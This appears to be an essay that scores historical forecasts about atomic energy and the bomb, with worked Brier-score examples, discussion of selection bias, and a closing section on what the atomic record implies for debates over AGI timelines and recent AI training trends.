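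They accepted the news after the nine o'clock broadcast, and Harteck soon worked out how the Americans might have built the bomb. He estimated that a mass spectrograph, an instrument that separates atoms by weight, could collect a milligram of uranium-235 a day, so 100,000 of them could supply a bomb. Together they would produce 100 grams a day, enough for the Hiroshima bomb in about 21 months. The American electromagnetic plant did use enormous machines of this kind. Harteck had known about the method during the war but had never expected a government to pay for it on that scale.

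Heisenberg found their surprise odd. He said a discovery could surprise anyone, but an invention should surprise only people who had not worked on it, and they had been working on this one for five years. His distinction is useful, but he assumed that people working on an invention in one country would know how fast it was advancing in another.

### Japan and the Soviet Union

A Japanese navy committee made that assumption most clearly. According to the Nuclear Museum, it met several times between July 1942 and March 1943 and concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the United States nor Germany could finish one during the war and Japan would need ten years. The physicist Yoshio Nishina, who led the army's research, took part. In Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan*, the nuclear weapons expert Herbert York says he believes that when the project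 closed, Nishina still thought the Americans could not finish a bomb during the war.

The committee was right about Japan and Germany, but it should not have applied the same reasoning to the United States, whose economy was about six times the size of Japan's. If the speed of the work were proportional to the size of the economy, work that took Japan ten years would take the United States less than two. Some steps cannot be hurried that much, but even working three or four times as fast as Japan, the United States would have had a bomb before the end of a long war.

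Soviet scientists disagreed. Abram Ioffe, who headed the leading physics institute in Leningrad, thought practical use was still a long way off. Vladimir Vernadsky, whose 1922 forecast had ranged from soon to more than a century away, was more impatient. In 1940 his son, a historian at Yale, sent him a *New York Times* article on uranium, and Vernadsky helped persuade the Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission that July.

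Peter Kapitza, who had worked with Rutherford in Cambridge, discussed atomic bombs at a public meeting in Moscow in October 1941. He said that even a small one, if anyone could make it, could destroy a capital city with millions of inhabitants. He thought the technical difficulties were very great and the outcome doubtful, but that the idea very probably had great possibilities. His forecast is hard to score because he gave neither odds nor a date.

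Early in 1942, Georgy Flerov correctly inferred that fission research had become secret. He and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and he was puzzled that American physicists had not responded. While serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh and found that the papers on fission had stopped and that the leading American nuclear physicists were not publishing on other subjects either. He wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet project.

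Suppose Flerov had put the chance of a secret American project at 20 percent before he visited the library. If he thought such silence was 90 percent likely with a project and 10 percent likely without one, he should have raised his estimate to 69 percent. The silence was good evidence that the Americans were trying, but almost no evidence about whether or when they would succeed. Stalin's government also had spies' reports on the British work, so Flerov's letter was only one reason it resumed uranium research that September.

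The Germans and the Japanese had also guessed that the Americans were working on uranium. In September 1941 Weizsäcker sent the German military a Swedish newspaper report about an Allied bomb project. Flerov differed from them mainly in how much he thought his government should do in response.

### What the public and officials expected

The article that reached Vernadsky was William Laurence's front-page story in the *New York Times* of 5 May 1940. Laurence wrote that uranium-235 could become an immense source of power if somebody learned to separate enough of it. He made the same case to a wider audience in the *Saturday Evening Post* that September. In 1943 the American censors asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, so most people heard little more about it before Hiroshima.

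Science fiction writers continued to discuss atomic energy. Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1944, described a uranium-235 bomb closely enough that American security officers investigated. His editor, John W. Campbell, told them that the physics came from published work. The bomb would not have worked as described, but the story shows that a well-read outsider could still learn what a bomb would be made of. Cartmill set the story on another planet, so it does not show when he expected a real bomb.

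Some people who knew about the atomic bomb project doubted that it would succeed. Harry Truman learned about the project in detail only after he became president in April 1945. He recalled in his memoirs that Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him the bomb would "never go off" and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Leahy's experience was with chemical explosives, which work on different principles. By later accounts, he still called the bomb a "professor's dream" in early August, after the Trinity test had succeeded.

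### Whether outsiders thought it was decades away

Forecasters did much better on their own country's project than on other people's:

| Forecaster | Own project | Other countries' projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army Ordnance, early 1942 | No help in winning the war; right | No help to the enemy either; right for the war in Europe, doubtful for the Pacific |
| Heisenberg, June 1942 | Years away; right | Might decide a long war with America; reasonable |
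| Japanese navy committee, 1943 | Ten years; right that it would miss the war | Not during the war; right about Germany, wrong about the United States |
| Leahy, 1945 | Would never go off; wrong | None |

The German answer in the last column was nearly right, but it would probably have failed in Europe too if Germany had held out until August 1945. The Japanese committee's forecast failed because Japan was still fighting when the bombs fell.

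Most of the evidence about physicists outside the Allied projects who had studied the problem goes against Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess that outsiders still felt atomic energy was fifty years away while the Chicago reactor was running. *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and says there is no clear evidence either way about people who knew of no such programme. In November 1941 Heisenberg had no doubt that a reactor was possible, and he thought his group could try a large one about two months after receiving the uranium metal. By June 1942 an experiment in Leipzig was producing more neutrons than the physicists put in. He expected a version three to six times as wide to run by itself, which would have needed 27 to 216 times as much material. Germany never completed a working reactor.

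Hahn gave the longest estimate among these physicists, twenty years for a bomb. The Japanese committee's estimate of ten years was for a country with few resources to spare. The public may have expected a much longer wait, but there is no good record of what most people thought in December 1942. Most of the physicists outside the Allied projects expected atomic energy within years, but they mistakenly doubted that anyone would spend enough to have a bomb before the war ended.

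## Scoring the forecasts together

Twenty-nine of the forecasts made between 1914 and 1945 are definite enough to score if we supply some of the missing dates and probabilities. In the table below, "own" marks a number that the forecaster gave or reportedly gave. We inferred the other percentages from the wording of the forecasts, using the same scale as before. For instance, a flat denial counts as 1 to 5 percent, and a plain statement that something will happen by a certain date counts as 70 to 90 percent.

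Brackets mark horizons that the forecaster did not state. Most of these are 20 years, roughly the remaining life expectancy of a middle-aged scientist. The last column gives the Brier score at the more favorable end of the range, then at the less favorable end. Assigning 50 percent to every forecast gives a score of 0.25.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Horizon | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
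| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1914 | Rutherford | Atomic bombs like those in Wells's novel | (20 years) | 5–25% | No | 0.00–0.06 |
| 1922 | Vernadsky | Release of atomic energy | (End of 1945) | 19–44% | Yes | 0.31–0.66 |
| 1924 | Haldane | Usable energy from atoms | Before travel to the moon | 10–30% | Yes | 0.49–0.81 |
| 1928 | Millikan | A large supply of energy from atoms | A billion years | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
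| 1931 | Churchill | A new source of power | (50 years) | 95–99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| 1933 | Rutherford | Useful power from atoms | (20 years) | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
| 1934 | Einstein | Practical use of atomic energy | (20 years) | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
| 1935 | Eddington | Practical use | (20 years) | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
| 1936 | Bohr | Practical use | (20 years) | 5–25% | Yes | 0.56–0.90 |
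| 1936 | Aston | Release and control | (20 years) | 95–99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Early 1939 | Fermi | Chain reaction | (20 years) | 10%, own | Yes | 0.81 |
| April 1939 | Bohr | A bomb | (20 years) | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
| 1939 | G. P. Thomson | Useful power | (20 years) | 50%, own | Yes | 0.25 |
| 1939 | Tizard | A bomb | (The coming war) | 0.001%, own | Yes | 1.00 |
| August 1939 | Churchill | A bomb | "Several years" (5) | 1–5% | No | 0.00 |
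| August 1939 | Einstein and Szilard | Chain reaction | "Immediate future" (5 years) | 95–99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | Chain reaction | (20 years) | Over 50%, own | Yes | Below 0.25 |
| May 1941 | Fermi | Chain reaction in uranium and carbon | (20 years) | 50%, own | Yes | 0.25 |
| May 1941 | Compton's committee | A bomb | Before 1945 | 5–25% | No | 0.00–0.06 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Uranium for one bomb | End of 1943 | 70–90% | No | 0.49–0.81 |
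| August 1941 | Experts reported by Lindemann | A bomb | 2 years | 91%, own | No | 0.83 |
| August 1941 | Lindemann | A bomb | 2 years | 33–50%, own | No | 0.11–0.25 |
| September 1941 | British review panel | First bomb | 2 to 5 years | 70–90% | Yes | 0.01–0.09 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Bombs | 3 or 4 years | 70–90% | Yes | 0.01–0.09 |
| May 1942 | American programme chiefs | Six bombs | July 1944 | 70–90% | No | 0.49–0.81 |
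| December 1942 | Military Policy Committee | One bomb a month | Three dates up to June 1945 | 1–5%, 5–25%, 60–80% | No to all three | 0.12–0.24 (average) |
| December 1942 | Physicists reported by reviewing engineers | Uranium-235 explodes | First trial | 95%, own | Yes | 0.00 |
| 1943 | Japanese navy committee | An American bomb | During the war | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |
| 1945 | Leahy | The bomb goes off | (The war) | 1–5% | Yes | 0.90–0.98 |

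The table leaves out Ramsay and Landau, who attached conditions without saying how likely they were, and Wells, who disowned his dates.

### How the readings change the verdicts

Only eight of the 29 forecasts include a number, and all eight date from 1939 or later. Among those numbers, only the two sets of odds in Lindemann's minute to Churchill are tied to a date. Before 1939, hardly anyone gave a deadline within a reader's lifetime.

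The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.42 when they are read generously and 0.52 when they are read harshly. Both are worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50 percent. Reading a denial as 5 percent instead of 1 percent still gives it a poor score, because both probabilities are far too low for something that happened.

The assumed horizon matters more. If we score the undated forecasts over five years instead of twenty, five of the denials become correct: Bohr's two, Rutherford's from 1933, Einstein's and Eddington's. The score for Aston's "no doubt" goes from almost perfect to almost the worst possible. The average score for the whole table falls to between 0.31 and 0.39.

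The gap between the wartime forecasters and their predecessors also depends on the horizon. With the 20-year horizon, the ten forecasts from before 1939 average 0.50 to 0.64, and the eleven from inside the Allied projects between 1941 and 1945 average 0.22 to 0.33. With a five-year horizon, the earlier group's average falls to between 0.26 and 0.36, and most of the gap disappears. The physicists of the 1930s predicted the next five years fairly well but did badly at predicting what would happen in their lifetimes.

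The scores also depend on which event each person was forecasting. If Rutherford in 1933 and Einstein in 1934 were forecasting only what beams of particles could do, each scores 0.00 instead of at least 0.90. Badash and colleagues conclude that all the hopeful claims before fission relied on making known processes more efficient, and that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon. So optimists and pessimists disagreed about how far physicists could improve methods that turned out not to matter.

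The errors changed direction over time. The flat denials made before 1939 all date from 1928 to 1935, when the first reactor was less than fifteen years away. The wrong dates that Allied insiders predicted from 1941 onwards were all too early.

Forecasts of cost were much further off than forecasts of dates. The MAUD Committee underestimated the wait for a bomb by a factor of 1.6. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times the committee's figure, and that running them cost about 70 times as much per bomb as it had expected. He also points out that the United States dropped its uranium and plutonium bombs three days apart, although they needed different factories and designs. He attributes the close timing partly to coincidence and partly to accurate scheduling, backed by enough money to speed up whichever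 bomb was falling behind.

### The explicit odds

Fermi's 10 percent, if it referred to a chain reaction, gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.30. The experts' odds of ten to one in favor of a bomb within two years get nearly the same scores, 0.83 and −2.40, even though Fermi gave a low probability to something that happened and the experts gave a high probability to something that didn't. Averaging such scores therefore hides the change from pessimism to optimism.

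We can't tell from one forecast whether Fermi was calibrated. If he had given 10 percent to each of ten unrelated possibilities and one had come true, his average Brier score would have been 0.09, even though he scored 0.81 on that one.

Seven of the eight sets of odds have an average Brier score of 0.46 to 0.48. Compton's "better than even" is left out because it isn't a single number. The average logarithmic score for the seven is about −2.6, but nearly two-thirds of that penalty comes from Tizard's reported 100,000 to 1, which he probably did not mean literally. Without his forecast the average is about −1.1. The Brier score limits how much one forecast can worsen the average, because no forecast can score worse than 1.

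Lindemann was one of the few people to give odds on a date, and he did well, but he was less reliable on related questions. Ruane (2022) writes that in autumn 1941 Lindemann persuaded Churchill to turn down Roosevelt's offer of a joint project, and that most other government scientists thought he was far too optimistic about what Britain could do alone. They were right, and a year later Lindemann reluctantly agreed that only a joint project was feasible.

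The panel that reviewed MAUD's report estimated that a bomb would take two to five years, but gave no odds. Denis Rickett, who took part in the panel's work, later recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that it thought two years was probably too short and five perhaps too long. That suggests the panel expected a bomb in three or four years, which is about how long it took.

### Four forecasters and four decades

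Scoring real forecasts means guessing at their probabilities and horizons, so this example uses invented forecasts in which both are fixed. In January of 1903, 1913, 1923 and 1933, four forecasters each estimate the chance of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction within the next ten years. Each forecaster repeats the same number all four times. A reactor achieved such a reaction in December 1942, so the correct answer is no for the first three periods and yes for the last.

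| Forecast each time | Score for each "no" (Brier) | Score for the "yes" (Brier) | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.245 | −1.16 |
| 10 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.21 | −0.65 |
| 25 percent | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.56 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The forecaster who says 1 percent narrowly beats the one who says 50 percent on the Brier score but loses heavily on the logarithmic score. On the Brier score, the first forecaster gains 0.25 relative to the other in each quiet decade and loses 0.73 in the last one, so three quiet decades are just enough to make up for the miss. On the logarithmic score, the gain in each quiet decade is 0.68 and the loss in the last is 3.91, so it would take six.

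The two rules suit different purposes. Forecasts of 1 percent and 0.001 percent get nearly the same Brier score, which is reasonable for someone who would do nothing in either case. Their logarithmic scores can differ greatly, which suits someone who bets at the stated odds or who decides how much to spend on precautions by multiplying the probability by an enormous loss.

The 25 percent forecaster comes first on both rules because the best constant forecast always equals the share of periods in which the event happened, here one in four. Nobody in 1903 could have known that share. If the questions had started in 1893, the best constant forecast would have been 20 percent. If the reactor had started five weeks later, in January 1943, none of the four periods would have contained it, and the 1 percent forecaster would have won easily on both rules.

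Forecasters could also change their estimates over time. A fifth forecaster who said 1, 2, 5 and then 20 percent would have an average Brier score of 0.16 and an average logarithmic score of −0.42, both better than those of the other four. Chadwick's announcement of the neutron eleven months earlier was a good reason to raise the estimate by January 1933, but some physicists became more doubtful in the 1930s.

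### Why 29 forecasts are not 29 tests

All the forecasts in the table concern one technology, and their outcomes depend on the same few facts about uranium. If fission had released too few neutrons for a chain reaction, the forecasts by Rutherford, Einstein and Eddington, and both of Bohr's, would probably have been right, while those by Aston and Churchill might still not have come true. Their scores would have changed together, even though the forecasters' judgment would have been the same.

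The forecasters also borrowed from each other. Einstein repeated Rutherford's objection about wasted energy, and the British review panel and the American Academy both drew on MAUD's work. According to Ruane, Lindemann supplied the facts for Churchill's popular science articles and Churchill wrote the prose. Lindemann therefore had a large part in three rows: Churchill's forecasts of 1931 and August 1939, and his own odds of 1941.

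By a standard formula, the average of *n* forecast errors with a correlation of *r* between every pair is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent errors. With 29 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Nobody can measure the correlation here, but even at 0.2 the table would be only about as informative as four independent forecasts.

A third problem is that dismissals are more likely to be quoted when they turn out to be wrong. Suppose that perfectly calibrated experts dismiss 1,000 proposed technologies, giving each a 2 percent chance. About 20 of the technologies will arrive. An anthology of famous mistakes can quote those 20 dismissals and leave out the other 980, and its readers will wrongly conclude that the experts forecast badly.

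Several dismissive forecasts about atomic energy were right, but hardly anyone quotes them. In 1922 Aston considered whether turning hydrogen into helium might get out of control and detonate all the water on earth at once. He thought the probability "too remote to be considered seriously". Wendell Furry was also right in 1939 to dismiss fears that uranium would blow up the world.

Failed hopes also tend to be forgotten. Badash and colleagues quote the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton, who wondered in 1900 whether discs of radium in tiny lanterns would soon light people's bicycles. Some good forecasts are just as obscure. The Soviet physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students in 1939 that fission meant a bomb could be built that would destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. He was right that such a weapon could be built, but his radius was about five times that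 of the destruction at Hiroshima.

Admirers can also turn vague remarks into successes. Ruane says that Churchill "predicted the advent of nuclear weapons" in 1924, but Churchill had only asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* says he warned in the *News of the World* that people may soon harness nuclear energy, and calls him right because Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission eight weeks later. But "may soon" would have been just as defensible if they had found nothing.

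The choice of technology creates the most serious bias. Writers pick atomic energy because it arrived, so any forecast that it would never arrive is bound to be wrong. Hydrogen fusion is a useful comparison because many of the same people discussed it as a power source at the same time, and no power station runs on it yet. If we score Churchill's confidence in 1931 as a forecast of hydrogen power by 1981, his Brier score worsens from almost zero to more than 0.90. The hydrogen bomb refuted Millikan's claim about fusion, but his doubt about hydrogen as a source of power has held for 98 years.

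### Larger and less selective samples

A fairer test would collect forecasts before looking at how they turned out. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, came closer by comparing Americans' predictions about many technologies with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it.

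Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions of no change across many technologies. His study is the best available check on the atomic table because it covers the same decades. People who expected nothing to happen mostly look foolish in the table. Wise's result is what we would expect if they look foolish mainly because atomic energy succeeded.

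He also found that predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which does match the atomic record. Wells, for example, predicted the date of the first atomic engine much more accurately than the effects of such engines.

Later forecasters were not obviously better. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" means 80 percent, and exactly half had come true, Kahn and Wiener's average Brier score would be 0.34, which is worse than if they had said 50 percent every time. They expected too much, which was the opposite of the physicists' error in the 1930s.

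Muehlhauser commissioned the largest of these studies, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It examined 769 forecasts from 16 reports on subjects such as population, energy and technology. Each forecast had to look at least ten years ahead and state a clear time frame, so almost none of the 29 atomic forecasts would have qualified. Mullins could determine the outcomes of 435 of the 769.

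Mullins counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. The rule therefore allows larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Wells could be wrong by about 12 years on his atomic engine and 13 on his atomic war, so both dates count as successes even though he disowned them. The MAUD Committee looked only 29 months ahead, so it would be allowed an error of nine months and would fail because it was wrong by 18.

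By this standard, every forecasting method in the study did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion. But Muehlhauser is not convinced by the study's model of uninformed guessing, and he thinks the results are hard to learn from. He notes that forecasters can easily build a good record by predicting easy things. Population figures, for instance, usually change slowly and leave a long series of data to extrapolate, while forecasters in 1930 had no such data for chain reactions.

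Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were equally likely to be too early or too late. The atomic forecasts also erred in both directions, but the doubters erred mostly before the war and the optimists mostly during it. A sample of forecasts from both periods could look unbiased even if the forecasters in each period consistently erred in one direction.

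## How the atomic record is used in arguments about AI

Writers who warn about advanced AI use only a small part of this record, mainly Rutherford's remark of 1933 and Fermi's estimate of 10 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made an early argument of this kind in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online debate about whether the dangers of AI are a myth. He contrasted Rutherford's denial with Szilard's idea for a chain reaction, which he dated to the following day, and concluded that the gap between an expert calling something impossible and someone seeing how to do it may be hours rather than centuries. Russell was answering people who thought the danger too unlikely to discuss, so he only had to show that it was not negligible. He did not think the example proved that AI would be a disaster.

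In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some people planned to start worrying about AGI once it was clearly near, and he argued that no such moment would come. Experts call a technology distant when they cannot see how to build it, which may be the case fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else notices even later. He thought people could rarely predict the timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. *Failures in technology forecasting* quotes a passage in which he gave a significant probability to "There's not much sign visible outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima".

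Toby Ord told the same stories in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, but drew a more careful conclusion. He accepted that a confident dismissal by eminent scientists is a reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it".

In *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to Szilard and Fermi. They conclude that people can sometimes see that a technology is possible before almost anyone else does, and that even an expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. They also say that some chances of death are too small to be worth thinking about. Their claim that Fermi remained a sceptic almost until his reactor ran is doubtful, because he gave its design an even chance of working in May 1941, nineteen months before it ran.

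Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Leading experts denied that anyone would use atomic energy shortly before someone did.
2. A breakthrough looks about as distant to experts when it is near as when it is far away.
3. People outside the leading group know less than those inside it, so they notice later still.
4. Confident statements that AGI is impossible or decades away therefore deserve little weight.

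### Aird's objections and the replies

In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird largely agreed with the conclusion but thought the stories were weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggested. He pointed out that Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to refute it, which Aird thought made the error less surprising. A commenter replied that this helped Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would inspire a discovery, and if dismissals regularly did so, experts would be most wrong about the biggest dangers. Aird conceded that his objection was weaker than he had thought.

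The objection applies to Russell's gap of a few hours, because Szilard had his idea in response to the speech, but it hardly applies to the discovery of fission. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while trying to identify the products of Fermi's uranium experiment, and they would probably have found barium in December 1938 whatever Rutherford had said in Leicester.

Aird's second objection was that Fermi's 10 percent may have been a reasonable forecast, since things with a 10 percent chance do sometimes happen. One reply was that a badly worded forecast can mislead people as much as a wrong one. Most people who hear "remote possibility" think of something well below 10 percent. The commenter compared this to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If everyone knew that such remarks meant a 10 percent chance of AGI,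 the commenter wrote, "things would look very different". (He doubted that most of these experts would actually go as high as 10 percent.)

Aird answered that listeners can ask for a number, as Rabi did. That works in a colleague's office, where Rabi took a minute to learn that what sounded like a dismissal was a reason for alarm. But the commenter was right about newspaper readers, who cannot ask.

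Another reply was that the exact number mattered less than Fermi's ignorance, since he lacked most of the information he needed to know whether a chain reaction was possible. This is a good argument that forecasting new technology is hard, but it does not make 10 percent and 0.001 percent equally good estimates. A 10 percent chance gives a government a reason to pay for experiments that a 0.001 percent chance probably does not.

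Aird also doubted the story that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. Wright himself told the story in 1908, recalling a remark to his brother that he may have made out of frustration rather than as a forecast.

Aird's most serious objection was that Russell, Yudkowsky and Ord drew on the same handful of cases, which they had probably chosen because they supported the argument. He wrote that someone who searches the whole history of technology for expert blunders will find four, almost regardless of whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that even examples chosen this way are informative if they come from a short list. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took nearly everyone by surprise, the next one has at least about a 2 percent chance of doing the same.

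Kokotajlo's figure is a sensible minimum, and a 2 percent chance of being caught unprepared by something that could kill everyone is worth a lot of effort to reduce. That supports Ord's conclusion about not betting our lives. It does not show that experts' denials are usually wrong, though a reader could easily conclude that from the stories.

### How close the denials came

How soon Rutherford's remark failed depends on which event counts as its failure.

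| Event | Time after Rutherford's remark |
| --- | --- |
| Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | A day by the usual account, perhaps a month |
| Szilard starts filing patent applications | Six months |
| Hahn and Strassmann find the evidence of fission | Five years and three months |
| First reactor | Nine years and three months |
| First test of a bomb | Eleven years and ten months |

Russell's argument uses the first row of the table. But at that point Szilard had only worked out what kind of reaction he needed, and the main reactions he later patented could not have worked. A similar event in AI would be a researcher correctly describing a missing component without knowing how to build it. The later rows matter more for deciding how to prepare.

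A weaker form of the first premise is still true. About seven years before the first reactor, Eddington and Bohr expected no practical use of atomic energy, and few people would call seven years a long warning. But experts disagreed in the 1930s, and Aston had "no doubt" in 1936 that people would release and control this energy.

The second premise fits the years before fission very well. Rutherford thought atomic bombs unpromising in 1914, 28 years before the first reactor, and called atomic power "moonshine" nine years before it. Szilard had no sense that he was close, and gave up one day before Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper.

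After the discovery of fission, the premise fails for people with access to the research. In 1941 Compton's committee forecast the date of the first chain reaction almost exactly, and the National Academy of Sciences gave a correct range of dates for the first bombs. Yudkowsky was mainly warning people without such access, but his limit of one or two years on forecasts is too short for insiders who know what they are trying to build and have the money to build it.

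How much an expert's denial should count depends on how much more often experts make such denials when the technology is far away than when it is near. Suppose you give a technology a 20 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and a leading expert then says it won't. If experts say this equally often whether the technology is near or far away, your estimate should stay at 20 percent. If they say it 80 percent of the time when it is far away and 40 percent of the time when it is near, your estimate should fall to about 11 percent. In neither example should it fall to 1 percent or rise above 20 percent, yet people who quote Rutherford sometimes argue as though an expert's denial were a sign that the technology is coming.

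### Insiders who were too early

Several wartime forecasts support the third premise. People inside the Allied projects judged the timing more accurately than the Japanese navy committee, which thought the Americans could not finish a bomb during the war, and than Hahn, who had expected one to take another twenty years.

The stories about Rutherford and Fermi leave out the insiders who became confident and gave dates that were too early. These included the MAUD Committee, the experts Lindemann consulted and the American programme chiefs. They knew more than outsiders, but they were also enthusiasts, and some were competing for money. Lindemann and Blackett saw the same results and made better forecasts because they discounted the enthusiasm.

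If the record is a reason to distrust a professor who says AGI is fifty years away, it is also a reason to distrust the head of an AI company who says it is two years away. But the Allied insiders whose dates were too early missed by between a week and two years, while Hahn was wrong by twenty years. Someone who learns that a well-informed group tends to be too optimistic should therefore add a year or two to its date, which still leaves little time if the date is close.

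That advice only works if AI today resembles the bomb project of 1941, when physicists knew the reaction and mostly had to build the plants. If it resembles the physics of 1933, some essential discovery is missing and an insider's predicted date is not very useful. People who disagree about AI timelines often disagree about which comparison is right, and that can't be determined from the atomic record.

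### Whether anyone needs a fire alarm

Yudkowsky based his image of a fire alarm on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reacted, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky explained that nobody wants to look frightened. He argued that a fire alarm helps by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave, and that no event would do this for AGI.

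Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms rarely work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks people start to act on a danger as evidence builds, discussion spreads and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of looking foolish slows this but does not stop it. She suggests that an alarm may help mainly by giving a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgment.

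The discovery of fission was the closest thing to a fire alarm in the atomic record. Physicists everywhere heard about it within weeks, and newspapers were discussing bombs by the spring of 1939. The American government responded with only $6,000. Yudkowsky can fairly say that people still argued about whether there was a fire even after this sign, and Grace can fairly say that a loud alarm was not enough to make them act.

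What followed looks more like Grace's account. Szilard pestered people, Frisch and Peierls produced a calculation, the MAUD Committee turned it into an official report, and American reviewers checked it. Roosevelt approved the Academy's plan in January 1942, three years after the news of fission. Officials who wanted to spend money could now cite the calculation and the reports, which is how Grace thinks alarms work. The process was fast enough for the United States to build a bomb during the war, but only a few people took part. As Yudkowsky said, the first clear sign for the public was Hiroshima.

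### A sharp threshold and a measured trend

Physicists can state the threshold for a chain reaction exactly. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. That is 10 fissions when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so an almost finished reactor produces almost no power. Once *k* passes 1, the number of fissions grows until something stops it.

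AI has no such point. Each generation of models does more than the last, and more than a billion people already use them, so a complete surprise is less likely than it was with fission. Forecasts are also harder to score, because authors define "transformative" differently and two people could disagree about whether the same system qualifies.

AI researchers can also measure progress in ways that had no equivalent in 1933. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's record going back to GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics.

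People who think fission is a poor comparison for AI can cite the atomic record. Rutherford had no data showing steady progress toward a reactor, whereas AI forecasters have measurements of past progress and can extend the trend instead of guessing whether an unknown reaction exists.

But the trend changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures for 13 of OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Ajeya Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further cut in the loss takes a larger increase in computing power. On METR's fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November. Someone who had extended the old line in February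 would have expected that drop to take until 2031.

The acceleration may have an ordinary explanation. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the fast decline partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and much of the evidence for it was already public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but he doubts this himself.

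Other measures of progress sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suspects that reasoning gave both companies the same boost at different times. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers are still trying to explain why the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indices of capability.

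A forecaster who tracks only one measure can also miss a large advance. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

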